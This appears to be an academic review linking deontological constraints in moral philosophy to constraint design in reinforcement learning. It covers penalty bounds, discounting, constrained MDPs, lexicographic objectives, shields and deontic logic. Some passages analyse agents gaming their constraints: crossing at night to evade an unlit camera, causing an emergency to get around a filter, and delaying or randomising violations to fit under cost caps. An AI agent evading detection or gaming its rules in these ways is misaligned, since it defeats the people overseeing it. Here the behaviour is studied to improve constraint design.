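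Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, goes further and justifies constraints without reference to the agent. He grounds them in the inviolability of persons, a moral status that forbids killing someone even to prevent more killings, no matter who would commit those killings or when. On a view of this kind, a bystander who could stop Alfred from killing the one should do so, even though five more people will then die. Portmore objects that an appeal to inviolability would also forbid Joe from letting Mark down for the sake of Bill and Frank. A defender could reply that inviolability protects people from killing and similar harms, and that promises need a separate explanation.

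Hammerton's examples give some support to explanations that start from the victim, because whether someone should break a constraint now to break fewer later often seems to depend on whether the victim is the same each time. Suppose Rudi has set up a scam that will take $100 from Suki's bank account on five occasions. He can stop it only by stealing $100 from her now, which will set off a warning. Many people would say he should do this, but should not steal from a stranger to protect Suki. The agent and the timing are the same in both cases. A purely time-relative rule against stealing would forbid both thefts, and a rule to minimise one's own thefts would require both.

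### Choices made before anyone knows who will die

Alfred might appeal to his victims' interests in another way. Suppose none of the six people at risk knows who would die today and who later, and each is equally likely to be in any position. Each then has a one in six chance of dying if Alfred kills now and a five in six chance if he waits, so as far as anyone can tell, killing now is in everyone's interest. Perhaps constraints protect people only from sacrifices that are against their interests, in which case the constraint against killing would not apply here.

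In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) calls this kind of view ex-ante deontology and argues against it. In his basic case, a runaway trolley is heading for two people in suitcases. Pulling a lever would drop a third suitcase from a footbridge onto the track, stopping the trolley but killing the person inside. If nobody knows who is in which suitcase, pulling the lever cuts each person's chance of death from two thirds to one third, so ex-ante deontology requires it. If everyone knows who is on the bridge, pulling the lever is against that person's interest, so ex-ante deontology forbids it.

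Ex-ante deontology runs into trouble when people learn their positions partway through the act. In one version, the lever is rusty, so you have to push it from 12:00 until the trolley arrives at 13:15. By 13:00, everyone will have seen where they are. Under ex-ante deontology, you should start pushing at 12:00 and stop at 13:00. The two people on the track then die, and the person on the bridge is mildly traumatised by the narrow escape. If you had walked away at 12:00, the same two people would have died, but the third would not have been traumatised. Kowalczyk thinks it can't be permissible to choose a course of action that is certain to have the same outcome as another available one, except that somebody is worse off.

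Sophisticated choice solves this version, since you would foresee stopping and walk away at once. But in another version the lever moves easily, and you can use it at either 12:00 or 13:00. Using it at 12:00 makes the two survivors listen to an extra hour of screaming. You foresee that you will refuse at 13:00, when you know who would die, so you act at 12:00. This kills one person and traumatises two, while waiting would have let you kill the same person without the trauma. You have also acted early to avoid learning who your victim is.

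You could instead stick to the plan that was best for everyone at 12:00, even after learning who is on the bridge. This is resolute choice, and it avoids the needless trauma in both versions. But then whether you may kill someone now depends on what people knew in the past. If you foresaw the situation thirty years ago, it matters whether you also foresaw who would be on the bridge. Kowalczyk finds this hard to believe, and there is no obvious limit on how far back to look.

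A deontologist can escape these cases by refusing to pull the lever even when nobody knows who is where, but Kowalczyk has a separate argument against her. He divides the decision into three steps, each of which affects only one person and halves that person's chance of death. Each step seems right, but together they have the same result as pulling the lever. He then describes a sequence of choices in which a deontologist who accepts each step but rejects their combined result ends up traumatising someone for nothing.

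She can resist by rejecting one of the steps. She might say that even if a risk is in someone's interest, that doesn't permit an agent to risk killing that person as a means, at least without their consent. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism", because it puts the way a death comes about above the interests of the only person affected. He concludes that we should give up constraints. Someone more confident in constraints than in his principles about everyone's interests could just as reasonably draw the opposite conclusion. For Alfred, an appeal to what everyone would have wanted is unstable if he will learn his victim's name before he acts.

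### A discounted count of violations

The following translation of the dispute into discounting is this text's own and not any of these philosophers'. Suppose an agent counts each of its violations as 1, multiplies it by γ for every step it lies in the future, and tries to make the total as small as possible. Five violations D steps from now count for 5γᴰ, so the agent will commit one now to prevent them when

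5γᴰ > 1.

At γ = 0.99, the agent will commit one violation now to prevent five later if the delay is at most 160 steps. The table gives the longest such delay for preventing two, five or a hundred violations.

| γ | To prevent 2 | To prevent 5 | To prevent 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 15 steps | 43 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 160 steps | 458 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 1,608 steps | 4,602 steps |

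At γ = 1 the agent minimises its total violations over its lifetime, as Côté's duty requires, provided the total is finite. At γ = 0 it gives later violations no weight, so it refuses to commit one now, which is the time-relative verdict. A more patient agent is therefore more willing to break the constraint now to prevent later violations. In the Atari game Skiing, giving later penalties more weight made an agent more careful about missing gates, but here the extra weight counts against the person at risk now.

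The delivery robot could face a choice like this. Suppose a faulty update will send it through five gardens in exactly 24 hours, and it can reach the engineer who could stop the update only by crossing one garden now. With steps of one minute, the delay is 1,440 steps. A robot that minimises its discounted count of crossings will stay out at γ = 0.99 and cross at γ = 0.999. The update matters to the example, because a robot in control of its later actions would simply keep out of all six gardens. (A designer who caps the discounted count, instead of having the agent minimise it, gives later violations the same reduced weight.)

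Discounting also shows that consistency alone doesn't establish Côté's conclusion. Suppose the five killings would come 200 steps after the one. At γ = 0.99, when the one is due, it counts for 1 and the five together count for 0.67, so the agent refuses to kill. Fifty steps earlier, the one counts for 0.61 and the five for 0.41, so the agent already planned to refuse. Its preferences never reverse, yet it doesn't minimise its violations. Consistency implies the duty only if we add the claim that a killing counts equally whenever it happens. Most people on either side would accept that claim, since a killing next year is no less wrong than one today. But a time-relative deontologist can accept it and still deny that Alfred should choose by adding up killings.

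Setting γ = 0 also misrepresents her view. If Alfred could prevent the five killings by spending a night in hospital, an agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to go. A time-relative constraint forbids Alfred to kill now, but it doesn't require him to ignore what he will do later. We could represent it better by giving a killing now a weight of 10 and each later killing a weight of 1. Alfred would then go to hospital to prevent the five later killings, but he would not kill one person to prevent them. However, his preferences would reverse. On Monday he would prefer one killing on Tuesday to five on Wednesday, but on Tuesday he would refuse to kill the one. Côté's argument does apply to an agent like this.

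No choice of weights explains why Alfred may not use the person in front of him. A count records the number and timing of violations, but not who has a claim against whom or whether anyone has consented. If Rudi steals from Suki now to prevent five later thefts from her, the undiscounted comparison is one theft against five. The comparison is the same if he steals from a stranger to prevent those same five thefts.

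## How large a penalty must be to deter a violation

The simplest way to put a constraint into a reward is to subtract a fixed penalty, P, whenever the agent violates the constraint. If the operator knows what the agent stands to gain, she can use the earlier break-even rule to calculate how large P must be. Usually she doesn't know, because she can't foresee every shortcut the agent might find, so she would like one value of P that works in every situation.

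### A penalty large enough for any gain

Such a number exists under two conditions. The reward at each step, before any penalty, must lie between a lowest and a highest value, which differ by R. And in every state the agent must have at least one action that isn't a violation. Any penalty above

R/(1−γ)

then makes every optimal policy compliant, meaning that it never commits a violation. The proof compares the best that can follow a violation with the worst that can follow compliance:

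1. Suppose the agent commits a violation now. At best it gets the highest reward at this step and every later one, and pays the penalty only once. Its return is then (highest reward)/(1−γ) − P.
2. Suppose instead that it complies now and always, which the second condition makes possible. At worst it gets the lowest reward at every step, for a return of (lowest reward)/(1−γ).
3. The first return exceeds the second by at most R/(1−γ) − P. If P is above R/(1−γ), this number is negative, so the violation is never the best choice.

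With R = 1, the penalty must exceed 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. No smaller penalty would deter violations in every task, because one violation might permanently raise the agent's reward from the lowest value to the highest.

The delivery robot usually needs a much smaller penalty. Suppose the hedge already has a gap and the operator penalises the robot for each crossing. A crossing saves four minutes, which are worth 0.39 of a parcel at γ = 0.99 and never more than 0.4 at any higher γ, so a penalty of 0.4 per crossing deters the robot however close γ is to 1. If the operator instead penalises only the damage to the hedge, and not later crossings, one violation gives the robot a permanent short cut. The penalty must then exceed 4.7 at γ = 0.99 and 64.7 at γ = 0.999, in addition to the scrape.

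If the reward has no upper bound, no finite penalty is sure to deter a violation, since some gain could always exceed it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives this as the main reason not to handle violations with a penalty on reward. He compares the problem to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite prize outweighs any finite loss. He also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, because an agent facing a negative reward would then gain by breaking a rule, and two violations would count no worse than one.

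Most real reward signals have a maximum, but the operator may misjudge it. If she sets P assuming that no customer tips more than five parcels' worth, a single much larger tip could lead the robot to go through the garden.

### When the violation comes later

The second condition is easy to overlook. An agent can comply now and leave itself no way to comply later. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is going too fast to stop in time.

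Suppose an agent can enter a corridor where it earns 1 per step for 100 steps. At the end, every available action is a violation, and no reward follows. If it stays out, it earns nothing. The penalty is 150, well above the bound of 100 for γ = 0.99. The agent still enters, because the discounted value of the rewards on entry is 63.4, while that of the penalty, 100 steps away, is only 54.9.

In the corridor, an impatient agent violates a later constraint to get nearer reward, and more patience would prevent this. At γ = 0.999, the rewards are worth 95.2 and the penalty 135.7, so the agent stays out. The usual worry is the opposite, that a patient agent will break a constraint now for the sake of distant reward.

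To keep the agent out, P must exceed the discounted gain divided by γ¹⁰⁰. The table compares this threshold with those for an immediate violation and for a corridor where the reward of 1 per step continues forever after the violation.

| γ | Immediate violation, endless gain | Gain for 100 steps, then a violation | Endless gain, violation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 376,000 | about 376,000 |
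| 0.99 | 100 | 173 | 273 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 105 | 1,105 |

The penalty needed rises with γ in the first case and falls in the second. The last column combines the two effects. If a violation can become unavoidable up to H steps before it happens, the same proof as before gives a bound of

R/((1−γ)γᴴ).

For H = 100, the penalty needed to deter a violation is lowest when γ is about 0.99, an effective horizon of 101 steps. A lower γ reduces the penalty's discounted value, and a higher γ increases the discounted gain from the violation.

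Thomas and colleagues prove a closely related bound for systems without chance. In their model, a violation puts the agent in a state it can never leave, where it loses C at every step. They show that the agent avoids both violations and the states that lead inevitably to them if

C > R/γᴴ − (highest reward).

In the corridor with no later reward, C must exceed 1.73 per step, which adds up to the discounted total of 173 shown in the table.

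The proof has to assume that H has some maximum, and the required penalty grows rapidly with that maximum. At γ = 0.99, a corridor of 500 steps requires a penalty of about 15,000, and one of 1,000 steps requires about 2.3 million. If corridors could be any length, no finite penalty would be enough for all of them. The assumption is reasonable for the simulated walking and running robots that Thomas and colleagues trained, which had to avoid failures such as falling over. Their algorithm looked ten steps ahead, and at γ = 0.99 a penalty ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight. The assumption is much less reasonable for an agent that signs a contract it will have to break a year later.

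### Counting violations without discounting them

A more direct remedy is to stop discounting the violations. In Alcaraz's design, which he names after Pinocchio, the agent separately learns the usual discounted reward and the expected number of violations for each action. Avoiding violations has lexical priority over reward. For tasks that end, he advises setting γ to 1 for the violation count, so that a distant but inevitable violation counts in full. The agent then expects one violation if it enters the corridor and none if it stays out, whether the corridor is 100 steps long or 10,000.

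Separating the two values doesn't help much if the second one has a low discount factor. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) describes an agent that estimates future failure separately, with its own discount factor. When Thomas and colleagues tuned several rival algorithms that use such estimates, they tried factors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and settled on 0.5 or 0.6 for every robot. At 0.6, a violation that is certain to happen ten steps from now counts for 0.6% of an immediate one.

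Discounting leads the agent to the wrong choice only when the agent weighs the discounted risk against reward. An agent that only checked whether that risk was zero would refuse to enter the corridor even at γ = 0.9. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a system without chance, the discounted risk of failure is zero exactly when the system never fails. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the counterpart for reaching a safe destination: the discounted value is positive exactly when the agent gets there without failing first. Learned estimates contain errors, though, and at γ = 0.99 a violation 1,000 steps away has a discounted risk of about 0.00004, which is hard to tell from zero.

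An undiscounted count also has problems. In an endless task it can be infinite, like undiscounted reward, so it can't distinguish a robot that crosses the garden once a year from one that crosses every hour. When extending their method to systems that involve chance, Thomas and colleagues use the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, which can't exceed 1 because the first violation ends the episode. But if the agent carries on after its first violation, this kind of measure gives it no reason to avoid a second.

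A designer who uses this remedy to keep the agent out of the corridor also accepts, perhaps without noticing, the view that Alfred should kill one person now to avoid killing five later.

### Calculating the weight for a particular task

The general bounds are set for the worst case, but a designer with a complete model of one task can calculate how large a penalty that task needs. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) give the agent its ordinary reward plus an ethical reward multiplied by a weight, w. The ethical reward has a negative part for breaking norms and a positive part for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if it does as well as possible on both parts.

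There is a proof that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight w makes every optimal policy ethical. Raising w far enough makes any unethical policy worse than an ethical one. The designer finds the unethical policy that needs the largest w to rule it out, and that weight also rules out all the others. In practice, the algorithm finds the policies that are optimal for at least one value of w, selects the ethical ones, and solves for the weight at which they score higher than the rest.

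In one example, rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent earns 20 at its destination and loses 1 at every other step. The ethical reward is −10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and +10 for putting it in a bin.

| Policy | Ordinary return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Clear the way without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
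| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

A weight just above 0.24 turns the −10 into a penalty of just over 2.4, slightly more than the agent gains by throwing the rubbish at somebody. The reward of 10 for using the bin is also discounted to 2.4 at the start, as it would be from four steps away at γ = 0.7. With that discount factor and ordinary rewards between −1 and 20, the general bound would require a penalty of 70, about 30 times what is needed when the task is known.

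The penalty needed depends heavily on which states the agent might end up in. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports a test of the algorithm in a simulated dilemma, with one ethical reward for pushing people and another for rescuing them. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began in the same state, but the weight had to be 3.56 for the agent to behave ethically from every state. If a designer calculates the weight only for the expected starting state, an accident or a fault may put the agent in a state where that weight is too small.

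*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) extends the theorem to a single measure of compliance with norms. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend it to several values ranked by importance. Their simulated vehicle balances safety, comfort and achievement (its own objective), and it drives differently depending on the ranking. Knoks and Slavkovik object to counting achievement as a moral value. Nothing keeps it at the bottom of the ranking, so a designer could place the vehicle's own objective above its passengers' comfort and still describe the result as aligned.

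The guarantee covers an agent that finds an optimal policy in the task the designer modelled. If she changes the discount factor or the ordinary reward, she must recalculate the weight. She also needs to know how every action affects every state, which is realistic for the task with rubbish in a corridor but much less so for a delivery robot in a city.

### What very large penalties cost

In theory, a designer who can't calculate the smallest adequate penalty can choose an enormous one without doing any harm. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards and under mild conditions on the system, some finite penalty produces a controller that is safe and as good at its task as safety allows, and that any larger penalty does too. Raising the penalty beyond that point doesn't change the best policy's return, because that policy never incurs the penalty.

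But an agent has to learn the policy first, and Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. If P is 1,000, for example, the robot has to estimate both losses of 1,000 and differences of a fraction of a parcel, and a 1% error in estimating the loss equals ten parcels. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) finds that the amount of data its algorithm needs depends crucially on the size of the penalty, so the designer must balance the amount of data needed against how closely the agent meets the constraint.

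Thomas and colleagues observed a similar trade-off when they fixed C at different values. With a larger C, their agent committed substantially fewer violations but took longer to learn to collect reward. Their algorithm normally recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. This keeps the penalty in proportion to the task's rewards, although a reward larger than any seen before could still make it too small.

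Penalties can still be a good method. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated safety tasks in which agents trained with penalties did better than agents trained with algorithms designed for constraints.

A large penalty can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. Suppose one road trip in 1,000 ends in the garden by accident. If P is 1,000, the expected penalty per trip is 1, which cancels the reward for the parcel, so the robot's best policy is never to leave the shop. The result is the same if the robot never strays but a faulty sensor reports that it did once in every 1,000 trips.

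Sensors that miss violations weaken the deterrent. If the operator detects only half of the crossings, the expected penalty is half of P, and she has to double P to get the same deterrent. Errors are harder to correct when the sensor consistently misses certain violations. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. The game's own achievement record registers only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode. If they had based their penalty of 10 on that record, an agent that had killed one cow could have killed more cows in the same episode without further penalty. They instead compared the state of the game before and after each step and counted every death.

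Even with an accurate count, the violations by Singh and colleagues' agents were concentrated in a few episodes. A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for the fifth violation as for the first, so it gives an agent no reason to avoid a few very bad episodes as long as the average is acceptable. Singh and colleagues compared two kinds of agent that had about the same average reward and similar average violations. In the worst tenth of episodes, agents trained with a weighted penalty committed 2.20 violations on average. Agents whose training objective scored each episode as a whole, and gave no credit for reward once violations exceeded one, committed 1.04.

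Detection errors are hardest to correct when the agent can influence them. If the garden's camera doesn't work in the dark, the robot can avoid the penalty by crossing at night, and raising P won't stop it. A higher penalty also makes evasion more valuable. At P = 1,000, a robot that would cross anyway gains almost as much by avoiding detection once as by delivering 1,000 parcels.

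## Keeping constraints outside the reward

Penalties and rewards are measured on the same scale, so a designer who relies on a penalty has to know how much reward the agent could gain from a violation. She can avoid this by stating the constraint separately. She might cap the expected number of violations, rank compliance above reward, remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or write the constraint as a logical formula that the agent's policy must satisfy. These designs differ in how much they still let the agent violate the constraint to gain future reward.

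### A cap on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total of a separate cost under a cap. In the version in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the designer supplies a cost between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, a cap, and a discount factor for the cost, which can differ from the one for reward. The delivery robot's operator might set a cost of 1 for each crossing of the garden and 0 for everything else.

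A common way to solve such a problem is to turn the cap back into a penalty and let the algorithm find its size. Mathematicians call this penalty, λ, a Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats these steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on its reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode.
3. If the average is above the cap, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below, lower λ, but never below 0.

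Suppose the robot makes ten trips per shift, gains 0.4 of a parcel from each crossing, and may cross three times per shift on average. If the penalty λ is below 0.4, it crosses on all ten trips, and if λ is above 0.4, it never crosses. At exactly 0.4, every policy scores the same, so no fixed penalty singles out the policy the operator wants. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that some constrained problems have a best policy that no weighted sum of rewards can produce. They make λ part of the state and keep adjusting it while the agent works. The robot then crosses while λ is low, which pushes λ up, and stops crossing until λ falls again.

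The multiplier λ is a penalty for violations that adjusts to the rewards. If every parcel becomes worth twice as much, λ rises to 0.8 and the robot still crosses three times per shift. Future reward therefore influences when the robot uses its allowance, but not how large the allowance is. This no longer holds if the designer caps λ, as Singh and colleagues did, because at the cap λ becomes a fixed penalty, which a large enough reward outweighs.

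### Waiting until a violation is cheap

If the cost is discounted, an agent can meet the cap by delaying a violation. Suppose the cap is 0.5, γ = 0.99, and a violation that is certain to happen has a cost of 1 at step 0. The cap rules it out then and still does at step 68, when its discounted cost is 0.505. From step 69 the discounted cost is below 0.5, so the cap allows it. The table gives the first step at which an agent may commit one such violation.

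| Cap | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |

Any cap above zero on the discounted total of violations eventually allows a violation. With a cap of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that commits no violations for 528 steps may then commit one at every step forever, because the discounted total stays below 0.5.

The wait might well be worthwhile for the robot. If only damage to the hedge counts as a cost, going through the hedge is worth 4.7 parcels at γ = 0.99, after subtracting the scrape. Waiting 69 minutes only halves this gain. The robot could also satisfy the cap by tossing a coin at the outset and going through the hedge on heads, since the expected cost is 0.5.

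The operator could recalculate the cost from the present at every step, so that an immediate violation always counts as 1. A robot that never randomises would then always plan to go through the hedge 69 minutes later, and so would never do it. But a robot that tosses coins could toss a new one at every step, and would soon get heads and go through.

In a task of fixed length, the operator can tighten the cap instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cap that limits the probability of ever being unsafe during a task, and finds that this cap gives the exact guarantee only at γ = 1. For a lower γ, the correction amounts to multiplying the permitted total by γᵀ, where T is the last step. At γ = 0.99, a cap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.18 for a task of 100 steps and to 0.00002 for one of 1,000. A cap that small rules out almost any risk at the start of the task,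 and in an endless task the cap would shrink to zero.

### When the best plan changes along the way

Most reinforcement learning relies on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. A policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it leads to, so the agent can decide by looking only at its current state. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) notes that the principle fails in constrained Markov decision processes.

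In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse an example that Haviv published in 1996. The agent's expected share of time in bad states must be at most 12.5%. From the start, the agent moves at random to a dead end or a fork, with equal probability. In the dead end, it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. At the fork, it can choose a path that pays $10 per step and puts it in bad states at most 5% of the time, or one that pays $20 per step and puts it in bad states 10% of the time.

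The $20 path would bring the overall expectation to 15%, so the agent has to plan to take the $10 path. But an agent that started at the fork would take the $20 path, because 10% is within the cap. The agent that started earlier and reached the fork gives up half its income because of a dead end it has already avoided.

Chong and colleagues show that the $10 path is still optimal at the fork if we accept that the possible dead end has used up part of the allowance, leaving a cap of 5%. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give an example where the cap becomes absurdly loose. In it, a woman must keep the expected share of time she spends broke to 30% or less. If her chance of winning the lottery is below one in eleven, her best plan is to squander the money if she wins, because such an unlikely win hardly affects the expected share. Similarly, a limit of one crossing a day on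 average would let the robot cross a hundred times on the one day in a hundred when the garden gate is open.

One remedy requires every actual course of events to meet the cap. That rules out squandering the winnings, but it leaves no acceptable policy in Haviv's example, since the dead end exceeds the cap whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions control. The dead end then doesn't count, and the agent takes the $20 path wherever it started. Deontologists similarly say that a person breaks a constraint by what she does, not by what happens to her. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead replaces the expected cost with a measure of risk that stays consistent over time.

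An agent can also track its remaining allowance as part of the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) does this and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its allowance. The aim is to keep runs within the cap with probability 1. If the costs were discounted, the agent could still wait until a violation fit within its allowance. Relative to costs at the current step, an unused allowance grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, so an allowance of 0.5 at γ = 0.99 is enough for a full violation by step 69.

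Offsetting also occurs within a single run. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) warns that the expected total cost can stay small despite a large cost at one step, if the costs at other steps are low enough. Its method adds up only the amounts by which steps exceed the safety limit, so a very safe step can't offset a dangerous one.

### Compliant on average

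Singh and colleagues' experiments in the survival game Craftax show how much an average can hide. They designed three dilemmas in which breaking a rule was meant to earn more reward. In "No Killing", the agent broke the rule if it killed a cow, bat or snail for food, although it could farm instead. In "Sustainability", each unit of wood it cut beyond eight per episode was a violation, and in "Proportional Force", a violation was killing a hostile creature more than five squares away.

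They compared four training methods:

- A fixed penalty of 10 per violation. In one version the episode ended at the first violation, in another at the fourth, and in a third it continued.
- A weighted sum of game reward and penalty, with weights on the penalty from 0.1 to 10.
- A Lagrange multiplier, with caps from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode on average.
- A per-episode objective, which scored each episode as a whole.

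With variants and controls, this took 183 training runs of a billion steps each. The per-episode objective gave an episode with game reward R and v violations a score of

σ(12(k + ½ − v))·R − ρv,

where k is the number of violations allowed, ρ is a small charge for each violation, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With k = 1 and ρ = 1, an episode with a reward of 34 and one kill scores 32.9. An episode with a reward of 40 and two kills scores −1.9, because the second kill wipes out almost all credit for the reward.

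On No Killing, an agent trained only on the game's reward killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes. Strict compliance kept about 84% of its return, whichever method the researchers used. The methods also looked alike at other levels of strictness when the researchers compared average return with average violations. This was to be expected, because some weighted sum can match any pair of averages on the shared frontier. The differences appeared in individual episodes:

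| Training objective | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Kills per episode in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average cap of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent killed nearly twice as often per step as the other two, so part of its excess reflects a more lenient trade-off. With a stricter weight, its worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.18 kills at a return of 32.9. The Lagrangian agent is the fairer comparison, and the per-episode objective had a small but statistically clear advantage over it. The gap was wider on Sustainability, where the per-episode agent exceeded a one-violation budget in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%, although one training run there collapsed.

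A control experiment gave a weighted-sum agent the same running totals that the per-episode agent could see. The totals made no difference, so the per-episode agent's advantage came from its objective rather than the extra information.

The per-episode agent still killed an animal in about half of its episodes. The first kill added about 2.5 to the return and incurred a cost of only 1, so the reward could outweigh one violation but almost never a second. Raising the budget from one to four didn't increase the average return, but kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 2.10.

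The study also varied γ. After each step, the per-episode method rewards the agent with the change in the episode's score so far, and these rewards add up to the final score only if γ is 1. The main runs used 0.99. Compared with matching runs at γ = 1, discounting lowered return by about 3 on No Killing, with compliance unchanged, and improved results on Sustainability. Unlike the horizon experiments in Dota 2 and Skiing, this one included simulated victims, and raising γ to 1 didn't lead to more killing. But the objective penalized violations so heavily that γ had little chance to make a difference.

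All the results come from one game, with three runs per setting. Proportional Force couldn't separate the methods, because even the unconstrained agent almost never struck from a distance. It also defined threats by distance alone, so killing a distant archer who was shooting at the agent counted as a violation. Singh and colleagues also trained a network to imitate their scoring rule from ranked pairs of episodes. In the training examples for Proportional Force, no episode had more than one violation, and at high returns the network scored episodes with three violations higher than episodes with one. For a robot that works for years, the operator would also have to decide how long an episode lasts, which could be a day or a decade.

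### Ranking compliance above reward

A lexicographic agent gives compliance lexical priority over reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms that provably converge to the best policies under such a ranking, and use them to impose safety constraints. In a simple version, the agent makes each choice as follows:

1. Estimate how many violations will follow from each available action.
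2. Discard every action except those with the lowest number.
3. Choose the remaining action with the highest expected return.

Future reward can't outweigh a violation here at any discount factor, because reward only breaks ties between actions with equal expected violations. In practice, learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so the designer has to treat small differences as ties. If she ignores differences of up to 0.01 expected violations per decision, the agent could commit ten extra violations, on average, over 1,000 decisions.

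A lexicographic agent may still commit one violation to prevent others. Shakerinava and colleagues compare such objectives to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or "through inaction" allow one to come to harm. A robot that minimised injuries would injure one person to prevent several injuries, as a minimiser would in Mary's or Alfred's place.

Giving a deontological theory its own score has the same effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) let several moral theories vote on what an agent does, with votes weighted by its designer's confidence in each theory. Every theory, including a deontological one, votes to maximise a total over time, which may be discounted. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that the choice of discounting probably has ethical implications, but their experiments used short tasks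 with γ = 1. A theory that forbids lying now, whatever happens later, would need a different representation.

### Removing forbidden actions

An action filter, also called a shield, removes forbidden actions from those available in the current state and lets the agent choose from the rest. The agent never considers the reward a forbidden action would bring, so future reward can't lead it to choose one, however close γ is to 1.

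The filter has to look ahead, or the agent may enter a state in which every action is forbidden, like a driver going too fast to stop. A designer with a complete model can prevent this by working backwards. She marks the states that have no permitted action, forbids every action that might lead to them, and repeats both steps until there are no new states to mark. If the starting state is marked, no policy can guarantee compliance.

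Filters suit prohibitions better than duties to act. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a robot that has to carry a parcel over a narrow bridge, where it might push people into dangerous water. A filter can stop it from pushing anyone. But rescuing someone who has fallen in takes a series of well-chosen moves, so the thesis proposes training a separate network for rescues.

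An agent may also game its norms instead of complying with them, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Suppose the robot may enter the garden only in an emergency. If it can cause an emergency, the filter will let it in without a violation, and the future reward from the short cut may make causing one worthwhile.

### Obligations written in logic

Some constraints are hard to express as a cost or a list of forbidden actions. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home-care robot rewarded for quickly reminding someone to take their medication, helping them shower and making their breakfast. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. The person may also linger over their coffee. Makarova and Abbas think a reward that balances these demands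 is easy to get wrong, so they leave the reward unchanged and state the constraint in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

Their formulas can include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering the hazard first". The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find a policy that satisfies the formula, ignoring reward.
2. Calculate the probability of satisfying the formula from each state under the current policy.
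3. In each state, work out how this probability would change if the agent took a different action there, and keep only the actions that leave it at or above the required level.
4. Among these, switch to the action with the highest discounted return if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

A large future reward might lead the agent to use up the whole 15% chance of failure that the formula allows, but not to exceed it. Delaying a violation doesn't make it count for less, because the algorithm discounts reward but not the probability of satisfying the formula. Makarova and Abbas accept that a threshold like 0.85 can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of a system's components.

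The algorithm always ends with a compliant policy, but not necessarily a good one. In a test with six states, the policy had to reach a certain square with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy with a return of 26, although the best compliant policy had a return of 79. Occasional random choices helped it move on from such poor policies, but under the rule about the goal and the hazard, the most successful setting still found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. These problems were small enough for the researchers to check every policy by brute force.

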